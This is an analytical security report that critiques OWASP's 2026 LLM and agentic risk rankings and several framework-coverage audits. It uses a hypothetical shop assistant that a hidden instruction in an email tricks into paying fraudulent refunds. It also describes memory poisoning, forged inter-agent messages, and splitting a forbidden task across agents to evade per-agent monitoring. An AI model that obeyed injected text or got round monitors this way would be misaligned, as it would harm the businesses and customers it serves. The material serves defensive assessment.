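The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, or on about 900 of the 1,200 incidents. His final label differed on 553. So he apparently switched to the models' answer after seeing it on roughly 350 incidents or more. He may well have been right to switch, because a second look at a confusing record often helps. But the blind first step was supposed to keep the models' mistakes out of the answer key, and the final labels are only partly protected from them. Having a second person label the same incidents would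 show how much of the disagreement comes from the categories and how much from the reviewer. Lambros and Wilson say this still needs to be done.

The paper also contradicts itself about incidents that fit none of the risks. In one section, it reports that the models marked 2,394 records, more than a third of the total, as out of scope. These included facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools, which were collected because the search for AI-related records used broad keywords. But in the limitations section, the paper states that the base classifier never uses the out-of-scope label and assigns every incident to one of the risks. The ranking is based on about 4,250 incidents if the earlier section is right, but if the limitations section is right, the counts include many incidents unrelated to LLMs. There may have been two classifiers, but the paper doesn't make clear which one produced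 the labels behind the ranking.

OWASP's agent security group supplied a small outside check, a collection of 46 incidents involving agents. The classifier's labels matched the group's on about 12 of them (26%). That is probably better than guessing among 20 categories, but it is a poor result for agents, the systems the shop cares about most. The authors call it "corroboration", which is too strong a word.

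Lambros and Wilson put more weight on a comparison of classifiers. They fixed the rules in advance, then had four other models relabel the evaluation set to see whether a better classifier would change the ranking. The original classifier scored 0.863 on a measure of accuracy that counts rare categories as much as common ones, while the other four scored between 0.69 and 0.75. The original's ranking of risks was also very close to the answer key's, with a rank correlation of 0.918, where 1 would mean an identical order.

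The experts' vote doesn't depend on any classifier, so changing the classifier cannot test the expert ranking or support the authors' conclusion that it is "robust". The contest supports only the narrower claim that, if one person's answer key is right, the order of the incident counts doesn't depend much on which of these models does the labelling. The four challengers were also not very strong. The authors call them frontier models, but they date from 2024 and 2025, and three of them are the models that originally labelled the incidents.

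### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If the experts and the incidents gave similar rankings, the problems with each would matter less. Lambros and Wilson measure the similarity with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two people each pick a top ten from the same 20 risks, and that six risks appear on both lists. They agree on those six and on the six that neither picked, so they agree on 12 of the 20, or 60%. Two random top tens would share five risks on average, only one fewer, and would agree on 10 of the 20, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

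The paper's kappa is also 0.20, but it is a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The authors calculated it for the 17 candidates whose incident rates they could measure. This result doesn't mean that the rankings share six entries. The 90% interval runs from -0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree moderately well or no better than chance. A narrow interval was unlikely with only 17 items and such uncertain incident ranks.

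Five risks account for the sharpest disagreements. The table gives each one's rank among the 20 candidates, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
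| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP said that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database, and says the count therefore understates the risk. Invicti goes further and tells readers that a low count means the defences are working.

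That may be true, but the data can't test it, because the databases contain reported incidents and flaws and don't record how many attacks defenders stopped. The explanation also seems inconsistent with OWASP's own advice that no reliable prevention exists, and with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. OWASP could reply that strict limits on what a manipulated model can do keep the damage small, so many attacks go unrecorded. But the same argument could explain away a low count for any risk that people take seriously. If a high count shows that such a risk is serious and a low count shows that people are defending against it, incident data could never lower its ranking.

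Lambros offers a different explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), a blog post published three weeks after the list. He argues that vulnerability databases undercount prompt injection because it doesn't fit what they were designed to record. A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular version of a particular product, but prompt injection usually has no faulty version or patch, and vendors often don't agree that anything is broken. About 95% of the labelled records come from vulnerability databases, which supports his explanation. The labelled data must still include some prompt injection cases, because the 93% precision could not have been measured without them.

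The labelling could also hide cases, because each incident gets only one label and a real attack often involves several risks. If the shop's loss from the kettle email reached a public database, one labeller might call it prompt injection and another excessive agency. Lambros and Wilson found that their classifier struggled to separate prompt injection from hidden context exposure, because many real incidents involve both. They also report that the original classifier put too many incidents into a few categories, including sensitive information disclosure. Some of those leaks may have started with an injection. The correction for recall can restore such cases only if the human reviewer labelled them as prompt injection.

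And many victims never report anything. A shop that lost three refunds would probably write off the money and fix the assistant.

All these explanations assume that the experts are right and the count is too low. The experts could also be overrating the risk, a possibility OWASP's explanation leaves out. Prompt injection had headed the list since 2023, and the paper names anchoring to last year's list and favouring whatever they have read about recently among the voters' likely biases.

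Of these, Lambros's point about what the databases record has the best support, because it follows from how the databases work and doesn't depend on facts about unseen attacks. The defence effect is plausible but untested. A group of companies could test it by logging attempted injections and reporting how many succeeded. There may also be less to explain than the headlines suggest, because the interval for prompt injection's incident rank runs from 4th to 18th, so we can't be confident that it falls outside the top ten.

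Lambros argues that limiting what a model can reach when it is wrong is useful whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth. Much of this dispute therefore does not matter for the shop, which needs its limit on refunds in either case.

### What lies behind the other disagreements

Misinformation has the opposite problem, with many incidents and few votes. The 2026 edition interprets this as a warning that wrong outputs now lead to wrong actions more often than practitioners think, because models call tools and write code. The concern is sensible for agents, but these incidents are weak evidence for it. According to Lambros and Wilson, the record contains a large volume of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation from AIAAIC. A fake video of a politician is a serious harm, but it is not evidence of how often a customer-support assistant states a false order date and then acts on it.

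A deepfake could also go under three different headings: misinformation, weaponised LLM abuse, or an attack that uses images, video or audio to get past a model's safety rules. The authors say that even the human reviewers could not reliably tell these apart. The heading that the classifier assigns most often will rise in the incident ranking at the expense of the other two. The authors therefore advise against reading the gap as a measure of how underrated misinformation is. Invicti's article omits this caution and calls the two-place rise "probably still conservative".

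Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 incidents of weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 labelled records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws, which probably contain few deepfakes. Either the category covers more than the paper describes, or many of those records don't belong in it.

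Persistent memory poisoning and the exploitation of MCP tools are most likely underrepresented in public records because these threats are new. The paper argues that expert opinion should count for more in such cases, since a list based only on recorded incidents cannot warn people about a threat before it causes harm.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice in Lambros's blog post to spend first where the vote and the incidents agree. A company that followed it strictly would put off protecting its assistant's memory until enough other companies had reported attacks. The advice works better for choosing among established risks, but even for those, accounts conflict about where the two agree. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry where they fully agree, then describes excessive agency as the entry where they agree most clearly. Lambros and Wilson place sensitive information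 disclosure near the top of both rankings but don't include excessive agency among their examples of agreement.

### Three tiers instead of ten places

To test how stable the final order is, Lambros and Wilson ran the blend 16,000 times, each time with a slightly different but plausible set of incident rates and expert ranks. A risk's rank is solid if it stays the same in almost every run, but if two risks keep swapping places, the data cannot show which should rank higher. The results support three tiers, shown in the table beside the published ranks.

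| Risk (2026 name) | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Tier in Lambros and Wilson | Sources used to place it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Top pair | Vote and incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Top pair | Vote and incidents |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Middle band | Vote and incidents |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Middle band | Vote and incidents |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Middle band | Vote only |
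| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Tail | Vote only |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Tail | Vote and incidents |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 | Tail | Vote and incidents |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Tail | Vote only |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Tail | Vote and incidents |

With the 75/25 weights, the top two risks are stable across runs. Prompt injection reached the top three in 99% of runs and sensitive information disclosure in 95%. But a simpler blend, which uses only the order of the risks and ignores the size of the gaps between them, puts sensitive information disclosure ahead of prompt injection. So prompt injection's first place, the most quoted fact about the list, depends on a technical choice that few readers will know about.

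In the middle band, the positions of excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning overlap. The authors regard excessive agency's rise into this band as a clear move, but its place ahead of the other two is uncertain. In the tail, unbounded consumption reached the top five in about a third of runs, and each of the other four did so in fewer than one in 20. The authors decline to rank those four, although the published list does.

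This affects how to read the changes in rank from 2025 to 2026. Unbounded consumption rose four places, but the incident data did not contribute to that rise. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh and improper output handling fell to tenth, but both are among the four risks that the authors won't put in order. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, warns that output handling fell because other risks became more urgent, and that it hasn't become safer. If the shop displays the assistant's replies on a web page, it needs to check them for malicious code as much as it did under the 2025 list.

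OWASP also claims that giving incidents a quarter of the weight is enough to move a risk by a whole tier when the two sources differ sharply. Misinformation is the obvious test because it has the widest gap between the sources, but it is still in the bottom tier.

On this evidence, a team that stops after the third entry leaves out risks that are tied with ones it includes. It should choose between the tied risks based on its own system. The shop buys its model from a supplier and gives it a tool that pays out money, so it has good reason to start with excessive agency. A company that trains its own model on data from the public web might reasonably start with poisoning, which ranks two places lower.

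## Measuring how much a framework covers

A ranking orders only the risks on its list. If OWASP had left out the threat that costs the online shop money, better votes and incident data would not have revealed the gap. To find gaps, an assessor needs a threat list from outside the framework and a rule for deciding when the framework covers a threat.

### From a threat list to a percentage

To measure coverage, an assessor chooses a fixed list of threats, defines a scoring scale, scores each framework against every threat, and then combines each framework's scores into one figure.

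The last step, combining the scores into one figure, can change which framework ranks higher even when the scores themselves stay the same. Suppose an assessor scores two frameworks against four threats, where 1 means little or no guidance, 2 means indirect guidance and 3 means a specific mitigation. Framework A scores 3, 3, 1 and 1, and framework B scores 2, 2, 2 and 1. If a threat counts as covered at 2 or above, B covers 75% of the threats and A covers 50%. If the assessor averages the scores, A ranks higher, with 2.0 to B's 1.75. If only specific mitigations count, A covers 50% and B covers none.

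The list can also omit risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, points out that nobody scores a category that isn't on the list. The remedy is to take a complete list from another source and check how much of it the first list covers. Of the twelve risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile, the Eticas taxonomy covers seven directly and four partially, and it has no category for intellectual property. That is 58% coverage if partial matches don't count and 92% if they do.

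### How 1,700 candidates became 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) applied the procedure on a much larger scale. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass work to one another and often share a memory, for a total of 3,088 scores. They work with Crew Scaler, a young US organisation that offers research, training and advice on AI, and wrote the March 2026 study in response to a NIST request for information.

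The threat list came largely from a generative AI model. The team first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then had the model look for threats in each component covered in the description. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for accuracy, overlap and scope, and the team revised or removed those that failed. The abstract refers to validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes only one.

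The count falls from 1,700 to 193 because the scored items are headings, each covering about nine specific threats on average. The review does not explain the drop, since the team still planned a separate literature search for each of "approximately 1,700" threats after it. One heading, on approval screens, contains six threats, including a harmless-sounding button that hides a direct change to a database. Another, on manipulated monitoring data, contains 32. A framework gets one score for all 32, and Nguyen and colleagues give no rule for scoring a framework that deals with only a few of them. TechIntelPro's news article *Crew Scaler Releases Agentic AI Security Study* blurred the distinction between headings and threats by reporting that the researchers had evaluated the frameworks against "1,000+" risk items.

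A stricter review would also have removed some threats. One describes customers annoyed that three agents in turn handle their refund request. This is a customer service problem that involves no attacker or breach, so a security framework has no reason to address it.

### The scores

Nguyen and colleagues scored each heading 1 (minimal guidance), 2 (moderate, indirect coverage) or 3 (direct and specific mitigation), and counted it as covered if it scored 2 or 3. The table shows the leading frameworks and two lower ones. The paper does not state all of the counts and averages, so some are calculated from its percentages and totals.

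| Framework | Headings covered, of 193 | Coverage | Headings with a score of 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 126 | 65.3% | 28 | 1.80 |
| CDAO toolkit | 120 | 62.2% | 9 | 1.67 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 120 | 62.2% | 6 | 1.65 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 | 52.8% | 19 | 1.63 |
| ENISA framework | 98 | 50.8% | 2 | 1.52 |
| NIST AI RMF | 94 | 48.7% | 10 | 1.54 |
| GAO framework | 79 | 40.9% | 0 | 1.41 |
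| DIU guidelines | 12 | 6.2% | 0 | 1.06 |

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a toolkit for responsible generative AI in December 2024. ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services, lists nine threats to agents and six strategies against them. ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency, GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, and DIU is the Defense Innovation Unit, also part of the US Defense Department.

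The names in the table can mislead a buyer about what the team scored. OWASP's 65.3% is the score for a suite of five documents on agents, so a company that reads only the agentic top ten may get much less coverage. The 16 frameworks did not include the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications or the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The NIST entry combines the AI RMF with a companion taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the taxonomy supplies the specific mitigations behind NIST's highest scores. The study describes ATLAS as having 14 tactics, but the current edition has 16.

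The 16 frameworks cover non-determinism least, with an average score of 1.231. This category includes problems that arise because a model can respond differently to the same situation, which makes tests and approvals less reliable. Data leakage is next at 1.340, then trust exploitation, in which one agent obeys another that it should not trust, at 1.369. Memory poisoning has the highest average, 1.578. These averages depend on which frameworks the team chose. At least four of the 16 come from the US Defense Department, and several are policy statements with few technical measures. A selection with more control sets would probably have produced higher averages in every category.

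### Checking the arithmetic

The three figures for OWASP are consistent. Every heading adds at least 1 point, a covered heading adds another, and a heading with a score of 3 adds one more. So the average is always

average = 1 + share scoring 2 or 3 + share scoring 3

For OWASP this gives 1 + 0.653 + 0.145, or 1.798. Even this leading framework scores below 2, the "expected minimal average score" given in the abstract.

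They don't explain why the minimum should be 2. A framework could reach it with indirect guidance on every heading, or with specific mitigations for half the headings and nothing on the rest. A team would need to know which, because the two would be very different to work with.

The abstract also claims that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This cannot be true if coverage means a score of 2 or 3. OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3% is a weighted average of its coverage in the nine categories, so it must cover more than half of at least one category. The same is true of every framework above 50% in the table.

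Some category averages are high enough to show that a framework scores above the minimum on most of the category's headings. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 headings about identity and provenance, for a total of 41 points. Each heading gets at least one point, which accounts for 19 of the 41. A heading can add at most two more, so at least 11 headings must score above the minimum to supply the other 22. By the same method, six of the nine categories have at least one framework that scores above the minimum on most headings. ATLAS does so in both trust exploitation and workflow architecture.

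The error probably comes from a different claim in the paper. According to the caption of a chart of the category averages, no category reaches the threshold of 1.6 "where a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage". That claim is about all 16 frameworks together, and the highest category average, 1.578, is indeed below 1.6. But the threshold doesn't mark a majority, because an average of 1.6 could mean that anywhere from 30% to 60% of the scores are 2 or above, depending on how many are 3s. It is defensible to say that the 16 frameworks give weak guidance on average, and that several of them cover most of some categories at a moderate level.

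### How the choices shape the result

The scale runs from 1 to 3. A score of 1 officially means minimal guidance, but Nguyen and colleagues also use it where they find no coverage at all, so a framework that covered nothing would average 1.0. This makes the weakest frameworks look closer to the best ones than they are. OWASP's average of 1.80 is less than twice the DIU guidelines' 1.06, but on a scale from 0 to 2, the averages would be 0.80 and 0.06, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

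*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) also uses three ratings, but one of them is "None". The paper compares five governance frameworks with a list of reasons why public bodies lose control of their AI use. One reason is that staff adopt AI faster than the organisation can govern it. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework gets "None" here because it has no mechanism for this problem. The AI RMF gets "Partial" because its "govern" function mentions keeping pace with AI but doesn't specify how. These reasons let a reader check both ratings against the framework documents.

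The cutoff between scores of 1 and 2 matters just as much in the Crew Scaler study. GAO's framework dates from 2021, before most companies had heard of LLMs, and Nguyen and colleagues say that it provides no specific technical controls. It still counts as covering 40.9% of a list of threats to multi-agent systems, because it scored 2 on 79 headings for general duties such as keeping data secure and having people supervise the system. If only a 3 counted as coverage, OWASP would stay first with 14.5%, ATLAS would rise from fourth to second, the AI RMF would overtake both the CDAO toolkit and ATFAA-SHIELD, and GAO would fall to 0%.

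Every heading has the same weight, but the nine categories range from 7 headings to 34. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 each and together make up just over half of the list, while injection has 7. A framework that covered only the injection headings would therefore score 3.6%, and one that covered only non-determinism would score 17.6%. This imbalance comes partly from how finely the team divided each subject. For example, non-determinism has separate headings for two planning algorithms.

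Comparing only the totals could lead the shop to choose the wrong framework. ENISA's framework has higher overall coverage (50.8%) than the AI RMF (48.7%), but Nguyen and colleagues write that ENISA's contains no guidance on prompt injection, which is how the fraudster got the assistant to request three refunds. They credit NIST's companion taxonomy with concrete measures against prompt injection.

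The restriction to multi-agent systems also affects the scores. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems. The team wanted to exclude risks that NIST had already addressed, and they name the AI RMF and its companion taxonomy among the relevant publications. They then scored those same two documents against the list. The filter let some familiar risks through, since the documents would otherwise have scored far lower. But to the extent that it worked, it removed threats on which they would have scored well.

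Much of the list describes failures that the shop cannot have, because it has only one assistant. A few headings do apply, including one about reviewers who get so many approval requests that they click "Approve All". That could happen at the shop if it set the limit for staff approval too low. A coverage figure for the whole list is of very little use for a system like this, so the shop would have to pick out the relevant headings first.

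### Who did the scoring

Nguyen and colleagues write that "we systematically scored each framework", but they don't say who gave the 3,088 scores, how they were reached, how many people took part, or whether an AI model helped. At five minutes each, the scores would have taken one person more than 250 hours. The paper reports no second scorer and no measure of agreement. The abstract lists the scoring as the last of the study's four phases, but the method section describes that phase as a literature survey, which was still under way.

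This matters more because the gaps between frameworks are small. OWASP leads the CDAO toolkit and ATFAA-SHIELD by six headings out of 193. Since a 2 means "indirect" coverage, a second scorer could plausibly lower six of OWASP's 2s to 1s, which would produce a three-way tie.

Some of the study's other findings depend on even less. The abstract recommends the CDAO toolkit as the leader in the development and operation of systems, but it leads OWASP by only one point in each phase. For operation, the averages on 109 headings are 1.651 for CDAO and 1.642 for OWASP, or 180 points against 179. For development, on 28 headings, CDAO has 54 points and OWASP has 53, which is OWASP's total of 347 minus its 115 points for design and 179 for operation. If a scorer had given OWASP one more point in each phase, the two would be tied.

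It also seems that nobody checked the text against the tables. The text says that OWASP dominates five of the nine categories, but the table of category leaders shows it first in four, including a three-way tie on injection. The paper also credits two different frameworks with the largest share of 2s. These mistakes don't affect the main scores, which come out the same when recalculated, but they give little reason to assume that anyone checked the individual judgments more carefully.

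OWASP's lead is the most credible finding because it holds for overall coverage, specific mitigations and the average score. It is also unsurprising, since the study describes OWASP's suite as the only framework of the 16 "purpose-built for agentic systems". A second person should score the frameworks before anyone relies on the rest of the ranking.

### An audit that counts faults

In an earlier audit, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), five researchers scored the AI RMF, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. They read each document line by line and recorded "security concerns", which they define as recommendations or policies that could compromise security if implemented as written. For example, they object that the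 AI RMF does not define "acceptable limits" and that the ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but does not require it.

Madhavan and colleagues found 136 concerns and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, allows for chance. The values were high, between 0.84 and 0.90. However, the team discarded concerns on which it could not agree, and the paper does not make clear whether it calculated alpha before or after that. Calculating it afterwards would inflate the result. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious, and a concern was kept if at least three of them accepted it. Despite these reservations, Madhavan and colleagues explain how they reached their judgments far more fully than the Crew Scaler team does.

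The audit's percentages are much less useful because they measure how serious the recorded faults are. Each is the number of high-risk and extremely high-risk concerns divided by the number of all concerns. The audit has no threat list, so the figure in its abstract, that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", doesn't mean that the framework covers about 31% of threats. If NIST corrected every minor fault and left the serious ones alone, its "gap" would rise to 100%.

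The percentages also don't match the paper's own counts, as the table shows.

| Framework | All concerns | High or extremely high risk | Reported gap | Recalculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

The reported figures would require 54, 21 and 24 serious concerns. Madhavan and colleagues classified the concerns using both a risk matrix and a separate set of numerical rules, which may have put some concerns in different classes. The recalculation removes most of the difference between the frameworks. One table also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI, which are correct in the detailed sections and a later table. These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025. Madhavan and colleagues revised it that July, so any number quoted should come from the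 later version.

The raw totals are no better as a measure of quality. NIST has 78 concerns and ALTAI has 28, but the audit links NIST's higher total to its broader coverage, and a document that gives more advice gives an auditor more to criticise. The audit also acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards. It is most useful as a list of vague passages. For example, a company that uses the AI RMF could look up "acceptable limits" and set its own limits.

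### Named gaps

A list of uncovered threats is often more useful than a percentage, because a team can check which of them apply to its system. Nguyen and colleagues name five headings on which no framework scored above 1. Two concern unpredictable behaviour in the planning algorithms already mentioned, and a third concerns data that leaks from one of them. The fourth concerns attackers who exploit an agent's efforts to save resources. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all that no framework could be expected to address. They describe all five as properties of advanced planning methods or hardware, which cannot be true of a catch-all. A shop whose assistant doesn't use those planning algorithms can rule out three of the five.

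*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) takes this approach with one of OWASP's own documents. It marks particular threats as "Not Covered" and explains why, but gives no overall score. In one of these threats, an attacker divides a forbidden task among several agents so that each part looks harmless and complies with the rules of the agent doing it. Monitoring each agent separately would not reveal the attack. In another, a security filter that removes suspicious text from messages between agents also removes context that the receiving agent needs. OWASP may have closed some of these gaps since August 2025, but a reader can check the current edition for each one.

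*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* calls its version of this policy "named gaps over weak matches". For example, it states that copyright and patents are outside what an audit of a system can measure, and that users need another framework for those. It could have claimed a partial match for intellectual property, since one of its categories covers leaks of confidential and proprietary data. That would have added a point to any coverage count that includes partial matches.

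## Checking whether a framework covers agents

A framework for chatbots may give good advice about an assistant's replies but none about its actions, such as issuing a refund. An evaluator can check whether the framework addresses five things that a simple chatbot lacks: tools, credentials of its own, lasting memory, messages to other agents, and errors that spread from step to step. The evaluator can then try the framework on real incidents.

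### What changes when a model acts

Guidance for chat applications concentrates on text, so its typical mitigation is a filter for offensive, false or confidential output, which doesn't address the effects of tool calls. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of 17 threats to agents, includes attacks in which an agent misuses its tools without exceeding its permissions. The shop's assistant is allowed to issue refunds, so a permission check alone would approve all three fraudulent ones. Agents can also combine tools in ways nobody planned, for example by fetching private data with one tool and putting it in a reply that a customer can read. A framework for agents therefore has to cover the amount, frequency and order of tool calls. OWASP recommends rate limits, checks before a call runs, and logs of tool calls.

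A chat framework can base access on what the logged-in user may see, but an agent often works through its own account, with a key that identifies it to other software, and may keep working when no user is present. If that account can refund any order, anyone who manipulates the assistant can use it to do the same. An attacker who copied the key could call the refund service directly, so filtering the assistant's input would not stop them. A framework that covers only the user's login omits who issues an agent's credentials, how long they last and how to cancel them.

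When an agent has memory, an attack can continue after the conversation that started it. Chat frameworks usually cover poisoned training data, which an attacker has to corrupt before or during training, but an agent's memory can change with every email it reads. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants false refund policies in the memory of a customer service system, and other agents that share the memory then apply them. OWASP's measures include separate memory for each session, checks on new entries, and snapshots from which a team can restore a clean copy.

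Suppose the shop adds a second agent that checks for fraud and tells the assistant whether to pay. A chat framework doesn't need to cover that message. OWASP recommends cryptographic authentication, which shows that the message came from the fraud checker and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is true. If the kettle email fools the fraud checker too, the approval will still have a valid signature. A framework for agents has to cover both forged messages and genuine ones that are wrong.

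Errors can also spread with no attacker involved. A person can still catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it. In OWASP's example, one agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and later agents confirm the mistake and act on it. Agreement among three agents amounts to only one check if the second and third relied on the first. A chat framework lacks a point at which something outside the chain of agents compares the result with the original records, and a way to stop the chain.

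By this standard, OWASP's LLM list for 2026 covers more than chat. It includes tools under excessive agency and stored memory under prompt injection. It has less on agents' credentials, messages between agents and errors that spread, which OWASP covers more fully in its separate list for agents.

### The ten agentic risks

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, although the title gives the year as 2026. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to cover agent security in more depth. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, reports in its summary, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that OWASP mapped each entry to the 2025 LLM list. The table uses the 2026 LLM list instead, and its matches are based on the definitions, not an official crosswalk.

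| Agentic risk (December 2025) | What it could mean at the shop | Closest risks in the 2026 LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The hidden sentence turns the assistant from one complaint to three refunds | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | The assistant pays the fraudster with a tool it is allowed to use | Excessive agency |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant's account can pay any customer, and the fraudster exploits that | Excessive agency |
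| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool that the assistant loads while running turns out to be malicious | Supply chain |
| Unexpected code execution | The assistant writes a script to sort orders, and an attacker gets it to run something else | Improper output handling; excessive agency |
| Memory and context poisoning | The assistant stores the false approval and pays again next month | Prompt injection; data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
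| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges a message from the fraud-checking agent | No close match |
| Cascading failures | One misread order leads the refund, stock and accounting agents into further mistakes | Misinformation, in part |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A member of staff approves a refund because the assistant's summary is convincing | Misinformation, in part |
| Rogue agents | The assistant pays refunds that nobody requested | Excessive agency, in part |

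The first six entries mostly make familiar risks more specific. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes the identity entry as the agentic evolution of excessive agency in the 2025 LLM list. In one pattern from the entry, a manager agent gives a worker agent with a narrow task all of the manager's access. In another, an agent keeps a login from one session, and someone misuses it in a later one. This detail is useful because a shop that read only "limit the agent's permissions" might set them correctly on the first day and never check whether a staff login was still in memory when the next customer wrote in.

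The supply chain entry differs from its LLM counterpart mainly in timing. Agents can pick up new tools while they run, so approval at launch isn't enough. A single check can also miss later changes to a tool. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to tools, went through fifteen clean versions before its publisher added one line of code that sent data out.

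The last four entries contain most of the new material. Human-agent trust exploitation matters a great deal to the shop because the £50 rule depends on a member of staff approving or rejecting large refunds. If that person sees only the assistant's summary ("supervisor has approved, item arrived broken"), they are in effect relying on the fraudster's own account. The approval screen should show the order record and the shop's own record of approvals, and mark the assistant's summary as unverified.

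The agentic list has no separate heading for overloaded systems, actions that nobody can trace, or the disclosure of sensitive information, though the first two are among OWASP's 17 threats. A team needs both the agentic list and the LLM list, because it would overlook some ordinary risks if it replaced the LLM list with the agentic one.

At the launch of OWASP's list of AI agent risks, Sotiropoulos and colleagues named an incident for six of the ten entries. They named none for inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust or identity abuse, though for identity abuse they mentioned leaked credentials in general terms. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* overstates this evidence when it describes the list as built from real incidents rather than theory. Even where an incident is named, it shows only that something can happen and doesn't establish how often.

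Version 2.01 of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, from June 2026, has better evidence than the 2025 edition. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while version 2.01 ties published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports to nearly every category. The new edition also has an incident tracker, according to *AMA Webinar*, Zenity's announcement of a session with the report's authors.

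Much of this evidence comes from agents that write software. Of the 53 agentic projects OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents. n8n, a workflow automation platform, has the most security advisories with 57, followed by Claude Code, a coding agent, with 22. A project may have many advisories because of poor design or because of close inspection and honest reporting, so these counts don't show which product is safest. They are also of little use for assessing a customer support assistant, because a coding agent runs commands all day, while the shop's assistant has two tools. The shop should give more weight to incidents that involve email, memory or payments than to the totals.

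### Prompt injection in six categories out of ten

OWASP's June 2026 report maps prompt injection to six of the ten agentic risks. Help Net Security gives the figure without naming the six, but they probably include tool misuse, memory poisoning and identity abuse as well as goal hijack, the most obvious candidate. OWASP's threat catalogue describes injection as a route to tool misuse and memory poisoning, and PointGuard AI says identity abuse often follows from injection.

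One attack can therefore fall into several categories. The kettle email is a goal hijack when the assistant takes up the fraudster's request, tool misuse when it calls the refund tool, and memory poisoning if it keeps a note of the false approval. Straiker, which sells security testing for agents, describes a similar chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. Anyone filing such an incident under one heading must decide whether to record how it began, how it did damage or why nobody noticed.

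But categories that share a cause can still be useful if they need different fixes. The £50 limit reduces the loss from tool misuse but doesn't fix the hijacked goal, so the assistant might still email the fraudster another customer's address. Clearing the memory prevents next month's payment but not today's. Goal hijack, tool misuse and memory poisoning should therefore have separate entries. Tool misuse and identity abuse are harder to separate at the shop, because restricting the refund account to the order under complaint would deal with much of both.

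The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to put defences than for counting incidents. A team that keeps an incident log should record each incident's initial cause once, along with every category that applies. If it adds up the category entries, it could count one email as three incidents.

The figure is also easy to misquote as 60% of incidents. It refers to six of ten categories, and one category might contain hundreds of cases and another only two. Help Net Security claims in its headline that prompt injection drives most agentic security failures in production, but the article gives no share of incidents to support this. By the article's own account, several of its main examples, including the postmark-mcp package and the LiteLLM compromise, did not start with an injected prompt.

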